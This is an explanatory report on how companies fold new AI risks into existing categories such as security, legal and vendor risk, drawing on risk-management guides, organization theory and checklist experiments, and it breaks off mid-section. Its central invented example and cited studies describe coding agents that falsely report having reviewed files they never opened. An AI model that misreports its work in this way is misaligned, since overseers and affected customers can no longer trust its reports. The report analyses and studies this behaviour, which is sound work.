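# How companies assign new AI risks to existing compliance categories

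## How a company decides who owns a new risk

Corporate risk management means identifying what could go wrong, judging how likely and how damaging each problem would be, and making someone responsible for dealing with it. Large companies do most of this through long-established departments such as legal, compliance and information security. When an unfamiliar risk appears, managers often assign it to one of these departments, whose staff describe it in the terms they already use.

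Folding means assigning a new risk to an existing category. The alternative is to create a standalone category with its own definition, owner, measures and reports. Companies have recently faced many unfamiliar risks from AI, and people who work on risk disagree about how many of them fit existing categories.

### Registers, categories and owners

The basic tool is the risk register, a running list of the risks a company knows about. *Integrating Cybersecurity and Enterprise Risk Management (ERM)* (Quinn, Chua and colleagues, 2025), a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes a typical one. Each row describes a risk as a short scenario. In one of the guide's examples, construction work cuts an unprotected fiber-optic cable and takes a company's financial systems offline. The row also gives estimates of likelihood and impact. Multiplying the two gives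 the exposure, which managers use to rank the risks. For instance, a 10% chance of losing $2 million is an exposure of $200,000. Other columns list the planned response, its cost and its status.

The row also lists a risk category and a risk owner. A risk category groups entries by theme, and the usual categories include financial, legal, cyber, privacy, reputational and supply chain. The risk owner is the person or department accountable for keeping the risk within the company's limits.

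Departments keep their own risk registers, risk staff combine these into a company-wide register, and executives work from a short profile of the largest items. Consistent categories let the staff add up similar risks from different departments. If a company has no category for a risk, departments can still record every instance of it, but probably no one will see the total.

Senior leaders also set limits on risk. In an example from Quinn and colleagues, a general wish that email work for most of the day becomes a tolerance of no interruption longer than five minutes in core hours. Staff then watch indicators that warn them when a limit is near. The security, legal or privacy specialists who receive a risk interpret and apply the tolerance, so the choice of department partly determines how much risk counts as too much.

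### The departments and the three lines

The legal department advises on the company's rights and liabilities and handles claims against it. Compliance staff check that employees follow laws, regulations and internal rules, and privacy staff are responsible for the lawful handling of personal data. The security department, usually led by a chief information security officer (CISO), protects systems and information. Quinn and colleagues define security risks as the loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability. Internal auditors examine whether the other departments' controls work and report to the board.

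The three lines model, from the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), is the usual way to describe how these roles fit together. In its 2020 version, the first line is the people who make and deliver the company's products and services, and managing risk is part of their job. The second line provides expertise, support, monitoring and challenge on risk, including in compliance and information security. The third line is internal audit, which is independent because it answers to the board and has free access to people and records. Auditors also don't give assurance on work they were recently responsible for. Second-line staff are always less independent than internal auditors because they are part of management.

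The lines are roles, and a single team can hold two of them. The IIA published a revision in July 2026, and its *Statements of Position* (2026) present the revision as a framework mainly for boards. The risk commentator Norman Marks, in *Is Risk Management a 2nd Line Function*, objects that the new wording leaves the second line without clear boundaries. He points out that information security designs and runs controls, which is first-line work, and also advises and challenges others. If a company assigns a new AI risk to its security department, the same people may end up running the safeguards and judging them.

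*Advancing AI Audits for Enhanced AI Governance* (2023) applies the three lines model to AI by putting the department that develops and operates the AI system in the first line, the risk management department in the second and internal audit in the third. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2022) proposes that AI companies use the model because it is often unclear who at these companies is responsible for AI risk. The model divides the work on a risk that somebody has already named, but it has no rule for choosing the name. The closest thing to a rule is Mims's (2026) remark, in *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model*, that second-line teams should be far enough from daily operations to notice emerging risks. But these teams specialize in existing subjects, so what they notice probably depends on what they already know how to look for.

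### Frontier risk and misalignment

Frontier AI is a loose term for the most capable current general-purpose AI models. Frontier risk is the risk of severe, large-scale harm from these models, either because people misuse them, for example to build a biological weapon, or because of the models' own behavior. Several AI developers publish frontier safety frameworks, which are policies that set out the severe risks they track and what they will do at set thresholds. Signatories to the European Union's code of practice for developers must clearly assign oversight, ownership and monitoring, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

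Misalignment means that an AI system pursues aims its developers did not intend. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines it slightly more widely, as a tendency to act in ways that conflict with the intentions of developers, users or society. It lists giving false information as one such behavior. According to the report, misalignment can arise when developers train a model by rewarding a stand-in for what they want, and the model learns the stand-in. In one experiment, feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that they were right, but did not make their answers more accurate.

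Frontier risk fits awkwardly into a corporate risk register because companies usually start from their own losses. In their guide, Quinn and colleagues describe boards that weigh each risk by its effect on the enterprise's mission, finances and reputation. In those terms, a pandemic that a model had helped to start would appear mostly as lawsuits and lost trust. The same guide does count harm to individuals, other organizations and the nation as part of cybersecurity risk, so the framework gives some weight to outsiders.

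### What exactly a company folds

A company can give a new AI risk the label, owner or measure of success of an existing compliance category, and it can apply one of these without the others.

The label is the name under which the risk appears in registers and board papers. The measure of success is what the owner uses to judge whether things are going well, such as the number of open defects or breaches. A company might create a new heading called "AI risk" but give it to the CISO and judge it by the number of security incidents, so that only the label is new. Another company might leave AI agents under "operational risk" in its reports but have an engineer count each month how often the agents' statements about their work are false. This second company uses an old label with a new measure, and it arguably knows more about its new risk than the first.

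A heading in a company's annual report is weak evidence either way. The measure seems to matter most for what people learn, because it determines when the owner can stop looking. Owners control staff and money, so the choice of owner matters most for what people do. Assigning the risk to an existing owner also tends to bring in the old measure, because specialists interpret tolerances in their own terms. The organization researchers Hardy and Maguire describe a fuller version of this, called risk translation, in which people turn an unclear new risk into a more familiar one and manage that instead.

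### An invented example: the false report

In this invented case, an insurance company rents a coding agent from an outside AI developer. The agent is an AI system that edits files and runs commands on its own. An engineer asks it to check all 40 configuration files of the claims system before an update goes live. The agent opens 31 files but reports that it has checked all 40, and the engineer approves the update. One of the nine unopened files contains a setting that lets anyone with the right web address read customers' claims. A customer discovers the problem two days later.

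The insurer could file this in at least five ways.

| Category | Owner | What the owner asks | When the owner closes the case | What stays unasked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software defect | Engineering | What is wrong with the file, and how do we fix it? | The corrected file passes its tests | Why did the report describe work that never happened? |
| Security incident | CISO | Who got in, and what did they see? | Staff have closed the access and counted the exposed records | Would the agent do this with no intruder and no data at stake? |
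| Vendor problem | Procurement | Did the supplier deliver what the contract promises? | The supplier gives a refund or a new version | Why did we accept the report unchecked? |
| Legal exposure | Legal | Whom must we notify, and who could sue? | The notices are out and the claims are over | How many false reports have harmed nobody so far? |
| Misalignment | A safety team at the AI developer; perhaps nobody at the insurer | What led the agent to report unfinished work as finished, and where else would it do so? | Tests show that the behavior has become rare | Which customers need help today, and who pays? |

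Privacy staff would also be involved, because the claims contain personal data. Internal auditors might ask whether the company has any control for checking what agents report, which is a better question than most of those in the table. But they would ask it after the fact, and only if the audit plan covered the subject.

If the nine unopened files had all been in order, the update would have worked, no data would have leaked, and no customer would have had a complaint. There would be no defect to fix, no breach to report, and nothing for legal to do. Procurement could object only if someone compared the report with the agent's activity log. Yet the agent would have done exactly what it did in the original example, and only the misalignment row would still clearly require a file.

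The case is invented, but the behavior is common. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, gave twelve models five file-review tasks, mostly 20 times each. The tasks were feasible, the files fitted into each model's working memory, and no prompt encouraged lying. One distinctive line from a file was enough to count it as opened. Agents left at least one file unopened in 67.9% of the 1,140 runs. In 80.4% of those runs, the final report was misleading because the agent either claimed a full review or didn't mention the unopened files.

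The figure from real work is lower but still large. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) checked 435 reports from actual sessions between developers and agents against records of what the agents had done, and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 of them (37.24%). The two percentages are not comparable, because Smyth and colleagues tested one narrow kind of claim on tasks they designed, while Yang and colleagues counted any unfaithful claim about the work. In *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), which classifies users' complaints, 10.3% of the complaints are about agents that misreported their own actions.

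The defect log would catch part of the problem, but a count of defects would not show whether an agent had described its work accurately. When Smyth and colleagues planted defects in files, agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed them at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that opened everything. False reports and bad work are therefore related, but only loosely. Yang and colleagues point out that an agent can accurately describe an unfinished task or misdescribe a finished one.

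Classifying the problem as a vendor risk looks weaker if the remedy is to change suppliers, because all twelve models produced misleading reports. Claude Opus 5 did so least often, in 36 of 100 runs. But a complaint to the supplier does reach the people who could change the model. Yang and colleagues warn that training may reinforce this behavior when automated graders reward an agent for announcing success without checking the record, and a customer can do nothing about that. Much depends on whether the insurer's complaint mentions a false report or only a bad file.

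The misalignment label can also suggest a hidden motive that nobody has shown. Smyth and colleagues define overclaiming by whether the agent did the work it reported, which requires no judgment about intent. *MCAIR* (2026), a paper on detecting the behavior from a model's internal states, uses "completion unfaithfulness" rather than "deception" because the latter is ambiguous. Smyth and colleagues note that OpenAI lists "overclaiming success" among misaligned behaviors in the documentation for one of its models. Since researchers still use several names for the same conduct, it is understandable that an insurer would use a category it already has.

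### The dispute over folding

The first argument for using existing categories is speed. On the day the customer finds the open file, the CISO already has staff on call, access to the logs, a budget, and authority to switch the agent off. A newly appointed owner of "AI behavior risk" would have to negotiate for each of these. Existing categories also make new risks easier to understand for the people who allocate money. Quinn and colleagues want security staff to report in a form that executives already know from other risks. They observe that companies often measure cybersecurity risk in improvised ways, and sometimes less rigorously than other risks. If companies still have trouble measuring a risk as well established as cybersecurity, they will probably have more trouble with a new category.

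Adding risk categories may also lead functions to share less information, and a standalone AI category could easily have this effect. The IIA's *The Case for Integrated Assurance* (2026) warns that company-wide risks become harder to detect when each function keeps its information to itself. It cites a Wolters Kluwer survey of nearly 2,000 risk, audit and compliance professionals, in which 60% said their organizations had not started integrating this work or were at an early stage.

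The same finding also supports the other side, because when departments rarely pool what they know, folding a new risk into existing categories can hide a pattern even if every case is handled competently. Suppose, again hypothetically, that the insurer has twelve false reports in a year and files five as defects, three as vendor problems, two as security incidents and two as legal matters. Each department sees a minor nuisance, and nobody notices twelve cases of the same behavior because no category exists for counting them together.

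Critics of folding also worry about risks that have no good measure yet. Barrett, Newman and colleagues (2025), in *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models*, tell developers to track important risks even when they cannot yet measure them. A register that ranks entries by likelihood times impact handles such risks badly, because there is no record from which to estimate the likelihood. Yet Barrett and colleagues extend the existing structure rather than start afresh. Their profile adapts general standards, including NIST's framework for AI risk, and adds what those standards lack for the most capable models.

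Much of the disagreement therefore depends on whether the old department changes what it measures after it takes on the new risk. The version of the example with nine harmless files gives a rough test. If the security or engineering team would still record that false report and count it with the others, the insurer has lost little by folding the risk into an existing department, and has gained staff and authority from the first day. If the report would not appear in anyone's figures, someone at the insurer is responsible for the consequences of the behavior, but no one is responsible for the behavior itself.

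## What theories of organization predict

Long before companies worried about AI, organization scholars were explaining why managers treat new problems as familiar ones. Some study how people recognize a problem, and others study how it moves through a company or what happens when a court asks about it. Much of this work rests on case studies and argument, so it is more useful for suggesting what to look for than for showing how common it is.

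### How a first guess becomes a fact

Sensemaking is how people in an organization decide what an unclear situation is, so that they can act. The theory comes mainly from the organizational scholar Karl Weick, whose *Enacted Sensemaking in Crisis Situations* (1988) describes two steps. People first focus on part of what is happening, guided by what they already expect. They then act on that part, and their actions often push it toward what they expected, so the expectation seems to have been right.

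*Sensemaking, Organizing, and Surpassing* (Weick, 2020) gives a medical example of the loop. Doctors who predict that an extremely premature baby will die may withdraw life support, and the baby's death then appears to support the prediction. The doctors may have been right, but nobody can tell from the outcome.

In the insurance example, the loop would be milder. A security analyst who treats the agent's false report as a security incident would check the access logs, find that strangers had opened the exposed file, and close off access to it. Each step is sensible and adds evidence that this was a security incident, but none would help explain why the agent reported reading files it never opened.

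Weick argues that people notice the events they feel able to do something about. Specialists look for problems that need their skills, and "they do nothing else because they see nothing else." In Butcher's profile *Karl Weick Embracing Curiosity in the Face of Uncertainty*, the management scholar Sally Maitlis applies this to organizations, saying that a company's leaders may not really see a weak signal if the company has no way to respond to it.

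People find it harder to give up an explanation once they have committed to it in public. Weick's main case is the gas leak at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India. Managers had chosen to keep a dangerous process secret, partly to avoid what they considered unnecessary alarm. During the leak, staff turned off the warning siren after five minutes and did not restart it until gas had been escaping for 90 minutes. Weick thinks the commitment to secrecy made it hard for them to see that alarm was now necessary. He based this interpretation on published accounts. Understaffing and poor maintenance also contributed to the disaster.

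It is less clear how strongly people's expectations confirm themselves. Weick (1995), in *Sensemaking in organizations*, holds that people look for a plausible account more than an accurate one, and that they tend to take later contrary information as confirming the account they have chosen. But Weick had earlier written that people seldom become completely detached from their circumstances, because their preconceptions are usually weak, their actions novel and their memories flawed. Compliance departments may be more prone to this detachment than most groups, because they write down their expectations and deliberately repeat the same actions.

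In *Sensemaking Reconsidered*, Sandberg and Tsoukas (2020) object that most researchers have studied sensemaking only when something interrupts people's work and forces them to think. They argue that people also make sense of things while absorbed in a routine. If so, a company may assign a new AI risk to an existing category without anyone deciding to, for instance when an engineer picks "defect" from a menu because the ticket needs a category.

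In their example of a grinding mill in a nickel plant, the operators start to pay deliberate attention to the mill when it falters. If they can't repair it, outside engineers take over and examine it as consultants would, with their own methods and purposes. Similarly, when an engineer sends a strange incident to the legal department, the facts are the same, but the people there look for a different kind of explanation.

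### What familiar frames are good for

The same theory also offers a good argument for folding new risks into existing categories. DevelopSense's *Maps and Plans* (2008) retells a story that Weick made famous, about soldiers lost in the Alps. One of them has a map, and they work out that going downhill will lead them to a river, and the river to a town. When they return, their lieutenant sees that the map shows the Pyrenees. Weick suggests that "when you are lost, any old map will do", because a map gets people moving and they learn more as they move. The story may not be true, and it leaves out any patrols that followed the wrong map and died.

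Weick argues more carefully in the 1988 paper that a firm explanation gives people enough structure to get their bearings, after which they can build a fuller and more accurate view. Acting also simplifies a complicated task, which helps because stress harms performance less on simple tasks. He doesn't think people would see more clearly without preconceptions, since those who lack institutional memory tend to be swayed by whatever stands out or by experience from irrelevant settings. A new team for "AI behavior risk" would therefore bring its own assumptions, perhaps less tested than the CISO's.

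Attention is also scarce. Jonaityte and Warglien, in *Attention and organizations*, explain that researchers have long seen organizations as a response to the limits of human attention, with hierarchy and the division of tasks directing what people attend to. If everyone at the insurer considered each unusual event from first principles, they would probably have very little time for other work.

But the wrong map worked because the hill did lead to a river. Familiar frames seem safest when acting on them quickly produces feedback that could prove them wrong. A CISO who treats the open file as a breach gets such feedback by seeing whether strangers stop reading it. In the version with nine harmless files, no feedback arrives, and the insurer could keep using the wrong frame for years. Severe frontier risks may pose a worse version of this problem, because the first unmistakable feedback could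 be the catastrophe.

People can also act on a frame while doubting it. Weick's example is wildland firefighters, who post lookouts and stay in contact based on what they know about a fire, but also keep at least two escape routes and a safety zone in case they are wrong. A company could similarly let the CISO run an incident while someone else records whatever doesn't fit the security account.

### How labels and channels steer a risk

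In *Categorizing Strategic Issues* (1987), the management researchers Jane Dutton and Susan Jackson argued that labeling an issue a threat or an opportunity influences who takes part in the decision and what kind of action they choose. Managers compare an ambiguous development with what they associate with a threat (bad, with a likely loss and little control) or an opportunity (good, with a likely gain and a fair amount of control). Once they have chosen a label, they tend to notice and remember details that suit it. An insurer that regards coding agents as an opportunity might tolerate a false report because the agents save money, while an insurer that regards them as a threat might take the same report to the board.

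The evidence for this theory is mixed. *Discerning Threats and Opportunities* (Jackson and Dutton, 1988) reported two studies in which managers were more sensitive to signs of threat than to signs of opportunity. This is mildly reassuring for risk management. But *Linking Issue Labels And Managerial Actions* (Ashmos, Duchon and Bodensteiner) noted that, at the time of the study, no empirical evidence supported the claim that labels affect how much top executives participate.

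*Strategic Issues*, a review of 77 papers, suggests a more basic problem with some experiments. They may have produced their results by giving managers a ready-made issue and asking them to sort it. When a researcher named Smith asked managers to define the problems in accounts of organizational situations, seven of the 1,376 definitions used the word "opportunity" and none used "threat". In another study, university leaders usually used the labels "strategic" and "political".

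Smith's objection may make the theory more useful for explaining how companies fold new AI risks into existing categories. He argued that a good description brings to mind knowledge that helps people respond, and that a word like "opportunity" is too general to do so. "Security incident" is specific enough that staff know whom to call, which procedure to follow and when to report. Departmental labels may therefore influence behavior more strongly than "threat" and "opportunity", the labels that Dutton and Jackson studied.

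It is hard to predict from fear alone whether a company will fold a new AI risk into an existing category or create a new one. According to the threat-rigidity hypothesis, organizations under threat fall back on well-practiced responses, which would encourage folding. Prospect theory holds that people facing losses become more willing to gamble, which might lead managers to try something new. George et al. (2006) combine the two to explain why organizations facing similar events respond differently.

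Labels matter partly because they determine where an issue goes next. In *Towards an Attention-Based View of the Firm*, Ocasio (1997) argues that decision-makers' actions depend on which issues and answers they focus on, and that this focus depends on the situation they are in. He also argues that the company's rules, resources and relationships determine which issues, answers and people come together in which procedures.

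Monthly defect reviews and quarterly board reports are both such channels. A manager who hears about the agent's false report in the defect review will treat it as something to fix, but the same manager would treat it as a reason to ask for a discount if it came up during negotiations with the supplier. The engineer who understands agents best may attend neither meeting. Attention theory therefore implies that a new risk will often go to whoever has a suitable channel, even if someone else understands it better.

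These channels can change. *An Attention-Based Theory of Strategy Formulation* (Ocasio and Joseph, 2005) describes strategy as fragmented and contested, with changes coming from both the top and the bottom of a company. A determined engineer can sometimes get an issue to the board. Power also matters, though Schildt and colleagues point out that sensemaking researchers have mostly neglected it. An influential department might claim a new risk for the budget that comes with it, or refuse one it is well equipped to handle. If this happens often, internal politics would explain assignments better than the fit between a risk and a department's tools does.

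### Why unfamiliar risks come to look normal

After a risk reaches a department, specialists assess it with their usual methods. Hardy and Maguire (2016) argue in *Organizing Risk* that these methods make unfamiliar risks look more ordinary than they are. They use the term "dominant discourse of risk" for the standards, calculations, forms and reports that lead people to treat risk as something experts can measure objectively, as the probability and size of a harm.

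Experts usually begin by collecting data about the past, such as accident records or laboratory results. They derive regularities from the data, including correlations and causal models, and apply these to a hypothetical future. Managers then decide how to respond. Hardy and Maguire call the effect normalizing, because an unpredictable hazard comes to look like a known and manageable risk.

They accept that this may work well for familiar, specific risks. When a risk is unfamiliar, experts may not know what the hazard is. Staff who still have to enter a likelihood in the risk register will probably borrow a figure from the most similar risk they know. This resembles the risk translation that the same two researchers found in a field study of the chemical bisphenol A.

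The same habit continues during an emergency, when staff follow plans that experts wrote from past experience. These plans can leave out what people on the spot know. Hardy and Maguire mention coal miners, who can smell gas and hear the timbers crack before a collapse. An engineer who has worked with a coding agent for months may sense that its summary is too neat, but an incident form is unlikely to have a field for recording that suspicion.

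For unfamiliar risks, Hardy and Maguire recommend questioning whether past data apply, involving the people who would bear the harm, and giving experts less exclusive authority. They expect this to be difficult because companies treat experts' conclusions as assessments and everyone else's as mere perceptions. They also warn that successful resistance can lead to even more activity in the name of risk. Their argument is a problem for advocates of standalone categories, because a new owner of AI risk could still make the mistake of estimating everything from past incidents.

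Hardy and Maguire's paper is theoretical and uses disasters mainly as illustrations, such as the 2011 Fukushima nuclear accident, where the plant's owner had not considered a tsunami a significant risk. Such cases show that standard methods can fail badly, but not how often they do, because nobody writes similar histories of the unfamiliar risks that those methods handled well enough.

### Protecting the company from blame

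The accounting scholar Michael Power adds a motive, which is to protect oneself or one's organization from blame. In *The Risk Management of Everything* (2004), he calls this secondary risk management. He distinguishes the primary risks that professionals are trained to manage from the secondary risks to their own reputation if something goes wrong.

Power thinks that growing demands for accountability encourage professionals to put more effort into procedures they could defend later, because they can control the record of how they made a decision but cannot guarantee a good outcome. They also become less willing to offer judgments that might be valuable but would be hard to defend. The company can end up with an excellent record of its risk management without managing the risk much better.

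In the insurance example, suppose the legal department advises engineers not to speculate in writing about why the agent misreported its work, because a customer's lawyer could obtain the document. The advice may be sound, but it would also discourage the only inquiry that could explain the agent's behavior.

Power's book is an essay, and its argument is hard to test because a company that wants to avoid blame often takes the same precautions as one that wants to avoid harm. Keeping records also makes people more careful. The two motives are easiest to tell apart when investigating a problem would reduce future harm but create evidence against the company, as with false reports that harmed nobody. If companies regularly investigate such reports and record what they find, avoiding blame probably isn't their main concern.

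### How companies give vague law its meaning

Laws that require companies to manage a risk properly may have disappointing results, and Lauren Edelman, a sociologist of law, spent much of her career showing why. She mainly studied the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, which banned employment discrimination but left employers a lot of room to decide what compliance meant. *Legal Ambiguity and Symbolic Structures* (1992) uses a survey of 346 organizations to show how employers responded by creating visible signs of compliance, such as special offices and written rules.

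*The Endogeneity of Legal Regulation* (1999), by Edelman, Christopher Uggen and Howard Erlanger, traces how personnel specialists promoted internal grievance procedures as protection against lawsuits before the courts had given the idea much support. Judges gradually accepted it. In 1998 the US Supreme Court ruled that, in some harassment cases, an employer could defend itself partly by showing that it had taken reasonable care and that the employee had unreasonably failed to use its complaint procedure.

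Edelman called this legal endogeneity, meaning that the content of the law comes partly from the organizations it is supposed to regulate. In *When Organizations Rule* (2011), she and her colleagues tested the idea on 1,024 federal court opinions from 1965 to 1999 and found that judges increasingly deferred to employers' internal structures. Deference was most likely when plaintiffs had little clout and when judges had to rule on things they could not observe directly.

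Both conditions could apply to AI. Outsiders can rarely see how a company tests a model or investigates a false report, but they can easily see that it has a policy and a committee. A rule that developers must clearly assign responsibility, like the one in the European code of practice, could produce little more than an organization chart.

Still, Edelman's evidence comes from employment law in one country. Symbolic compliance is also not the same as fraud, since the staff of a new office may take its purpose seriously and gradually make it effective. Courts also have good reason to give credit to companies that create such offices, because fewer companies would create them otherwise.

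### Five predictions

These theories suggest five predictions about what companies do with a new risk. Each describes a tendency, so a single exception would not refute it.

1. A new risk goes to the department whose tools or reporting duties fit, whoever understands it best. This follows from Weick's point about ability and from Ocasio's channels. Only cases where the best-equipped department and the best-informed people are different can test it. It would be wrong if companies in such cases usually chose the people who understood the risk and then gave them the tools, or if the choice mostly followed internal politics.

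2. The description of the risk shrinks to what that department measures, mainly harm to the company. Evidence against this would be registers and internal reports that continue to track harm to outsiders, or the behavior behind the harm, long after a department has taken over. Annual reports are a weak test because companies write them for investors, so they would emphasize harm to the company in any case.

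3. Whatever fits no department has no owner. This is the hardest prediction to check, since a risk without an owner leaves few records. Researchers would have to start from an independent list of risks and ask who is responsible for each. If companies could usually name someone with the time and authority to act, even for the risks that match no department, the prediction would fail.

4. A standalone category usually follows a large loss or a legal duty. Weick expects people to hold on to a committed explanation until a crisis is well advanced, and Edelman's employers created new offices after a new law. The prediction would be refuted if most standalone categories turned out to have appeared earlier, for example because staff had noticed a pattern in minor incidents. Dates matter here, since companies may create a category in anticipation of a law that everyone expects.

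5. Under vague rules, symbolic compliance comes to count as proof. To refute this, one would need to find that courts, regulators and auditors regularly ask whether a policy works, and reject it when it does not. It would also fail if the policies they accept generally turn out to be effective, because accepting them would then be a reasonable shortcut.

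## Experiments on checklists, labels and missed risks

The five predictions are about companies, but the most relevant controlled experiments mostly tested individuals. Researchers gave students, mechanics, auditors or managers a short task, changed a list or a label, and compared the answers. None of the experiments tested how a company handles AI, and the participants had no budgets to defend and usually no colleagues to correct them. The experiments are still useful because a risk register is also a list that someone fills in.

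### The car that would not start

A fault tree is a diagram of the ways something could fail, grouped under headings. In *Fault Trees* (1978), the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein tested whether people notice when such a diagram is incomplete. *Facts vs. Fears* (1980), by the same researchers, gives the detailed results.

College students looked at a tree of reasons why a car might not start and estimated how many of every 100 delays each heading in the tree accounted for. One group saw the full tree, which had six headings plus one for "all other problems". Two other groups saw trees with three of the six headings removed. Everyone was told in the instructions that the headings probably did not cover every possibility.

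Students who allowed for the missing headings would have moved those headings' whole share to "all other problems". The table compares one group's answers with two calculations from the full-tree figures. The first assumes the students allowed for everything missing, and the second assumes they forgot it and scaled up the shares that remained.

| Cause | Full tree (93 people) | Short tree (29 people) | If they had allowed for the gap | If they had forgotten the gap |
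|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | 26.4% | 43.2% | 26.4% | 43.2% |
| Fuel system | 19.3% | 30.9% | 19.3% | 31.6% |
| Engine | 7.6% | 11.6% | 7.6% | 12.4% |
| Starting system | 19.5% | not shown | not shown | not shown |
| Ignition system | 14.4% | not shown | not shown | not shown |
| Mischief | 5.1% | not shown | not shown | not shown |
| All other problems | 7.8% | 14.0% | 46.8% | 12.8% |

The students' answers are very close to the last column. The three missing headings had accounted for 39% of delays, but "all other problems" grew by only about 6 percentage points, or 16% of the missing share. The other short tree left out the battery, fuel and engine headings, which had accounted for 53% of delays. In that tree, "all other problems" rose to 22.7%, when it should have reached 61.1%. This group of 26 did a little better, perhaps because people readily think of the battery when a car won't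 start.

The researchers repeated the experiment with professional mechanics, who averaged about 15 years' experience. Slovic and colleagues describe them as almost as insensitive to the omissions as ordinary people, which seems a little harsh because the mechanics moved about 41% of the missing share to "all other problems", compared with 16% for the students who saw the same short tree. But there were only 29 mechanics, and their figure for "all other problems" was still less than half what it should have been.

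The researchers found the same pattern in a second study with ordinary participants. People who saw a short tree also thought the overall chance of a car failing to start was lower. If this happens in companies, an incomplete risk register would hide particular risks and also make the whole business look safer.

These results are most relevant to the third prediction, that whatever fits no department has no owner. They support one step in it, that people tend to overlook problems that have no heading. They don't show that a company would leave such a problem without an owner once somebody had pointed it out. A company also has months to think, and one department's list may include what another's leaves out. But staff often start from last year's register, so an omission could last a long time. The same concern applies to AI developers' fixed lists of severe risks.

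The reason people make this mistake is less clear. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, again found that people do not fully transfer the missing probability, and they tested three explanations. The first is availability, which means that people judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. The second is ambiguity about what each heading covers. For instance, someone who sees no heading for the starting system might count a dead starter motor as a battery problem. The third is credibility, since people may reasonably assume that whoever drew the tree included the main causes.

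Each explanation would call for a different remedy. If availability is the main cause, staff should write down risks before they see the official list. If ambiguity is the main cause, the participants were putting the missing problems under existing headings, and clearer definitions would help more. If people trust the list too much, its writers could say what they left out and why, although the general warning in the 1978 experiment helped little.

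The 1978 experiments also give a reason to be careful about creating new categories. When the researchers split one branch into two, people judged that cause more important, although nothing about the car had changed. So a risk may look too small when it is included in a broader category and too large when it is split across several headings. Slovic and colleagues add that merely discussing an unlikely hazard can make it seem more likely, regardless of the evidence. They mention the scientists who soon regretted drawing attention to remote dangers of recombinant DNA research, which combines genetic material from different organisms.

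### Auditors and red flags

Auditors often use lists of warning signs, called red flags, to judge whether a company's managers may be committing fraud. In a 1989 experiment by the accounting researcher Karen Pincus, some auditors used a red-flag questionnaire to assess a case and others relied on their own judgment. Those with the questionnaire considered a wider and more uniform set of evidence. But when the case involved a real fraud, they assessed it less accurately than the auditors without one. When there was no fraud, the questionnaire made no clear difference.

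Asare and Wright (2004), in *The Effectiveness of Alternative Risk Assessment and Program Planning Tools*, gave 69 auditors a case in which the US Securities and Exchange Commission had taken action over fraud. Some auditors had a standard risk checklist and others did not. Some had a standard audit program (a ready-made set of procedures), while others had to design their own. The researchers compared the auditors' plans with a benchmark that a panel of experts had validated.

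Auditors with the checklist rated the risk of fraud lower than those without it, and auditors with the standard program planned less effective procedures. Auditors who saw more risk did not plan better procedures, though they were more willing to consult a fraud specialist. A higher score in a risk register may therefore not improve what people do about a risk unless it also leads them to consult someone who understands it.

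Asare and Wright used only a fraudulent company, so any tool that made auditors less suspicious would have looked bad. With an honest company, the same tool might have saved a lot of unnecessary work. Fraud is also an established risk category, so these experiments show that a standard list can weaken judgment even when a risk already has a category, which is a different problem from having no category.

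One possible reason is that a long checklist contains many reassuring answers, which can dilute the effect of one worrying fact. *Disclosure Checklists and Auditors' Judgments of Aggressive Accounting* (2017) proposes that completing a disclosure checklist also puts auditors in a less critical state of mind, which makes them more lenient towards the client, particularly when management appoints them. The checklist helps auditors confirm that a company has published the required information, but it doesn't test whether the company's accounting is too aggressive. If the theory is right, this would be a small example of the fifth prediction, that evidence of a procedure comes to count as evidence of a good result.

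Auditors may also be using the wrong signs of fraud. North Carolina State University's *Study IDs Best 'Red Flags' Auditors Can Use to Spot Financial Fraud* reports that the benchmarks auditors use most often were less effective at identifying fraud than rarer ones. This fits the second prediction, that a department describes a risk by what it already measures. But a common benchmark might also become less effective because dishonest managers learn to keep that figure looking normal.

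Boritz and Timoshenko (2014), in *On the Use of Checklists in Auditing*, argue that people have drawn too broad a conclusion from the red-flag experiments. Much of the criticism concerns generic lists whose answers auditors weigh by judgment alone. Boritz and Timoshenko suggest adapting the list to the client and combining the answers with a formal model. This sounds sensible for fraud, where past cases can show which signs matter, but a company facing a new AI risk would usually have too few cases to build such a model.

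A different prompt may be more useful there. In a University of Georgia thesis, *The Effect of an Intentional Strategy and Forming Expectations*, auditors who had to link the red flags explicitly to what the client's managers were trying to achieve identified more of the relevant fraud risks. The prompt made them explain how the signs fitted together instead of recording each one separately. The insurer in the earlier example could similarly ask what would make an agent report files it had not opened, whichever department receives the incident.

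### Where checklists help

Checklists have a better record when people already know what to do but sometimes forget to do it. The surgeon Atul Gawande made this case in *The Checklist Manifesto*. As the American Academy of Actuaries' *Up To Code* summarizes it, a checklist can improve complex professional work by ensuring that people take the necessary steps. A 2009 study by Haynes and colleagues followed patients at eight hospitals before and after the hospitals introduced a surgical safety checklist. The death rate fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and the rate of major complications fell from 11% to 7%.

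Surgical checklists were less successful in Ontario, Canada, where Urbach and colleagues (2014) found no significant fall in deaths or complications after hospitals introduced them. In *More Than a Tick Box*, Burian, Clebone and Dismukes (2018) call the evidence for medical checklists mixed and recommend paying more attention to the people who use them, from the first draft until the list is retired. The two surgical studies may differ partly because staff in one took the checklist more seriously, though a before-and-after comparison can also exaggerate a benefit if care was improving anyway.

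This supports using existing categories. After a data leak, a security checklist can remind staff to close off access, keep the logs and tell the right people, and a new AI team would be foolish to write its own. But an item such as "has someone closed the access?" has a known correct answer, unlike the broader question of whether anything else is wrong with the agent. Staff may take a completed list as a sign that they can stop asking that broader question.

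### When a small fine changes the question

In *Sanctioning Systems, Decision Frames, and Cooperation*, Tenbrunsel and Messick (1999) studied how rules influence what kind of decision people think they are making. Participants acted as managers of factories whose industry had agreed to run costly equipment to reduce toxic emissions. The agreement benefited everyone, but each participant could gain by breaking it. Some participants faced a weak sanction, a small fine with a small chance of inspection.

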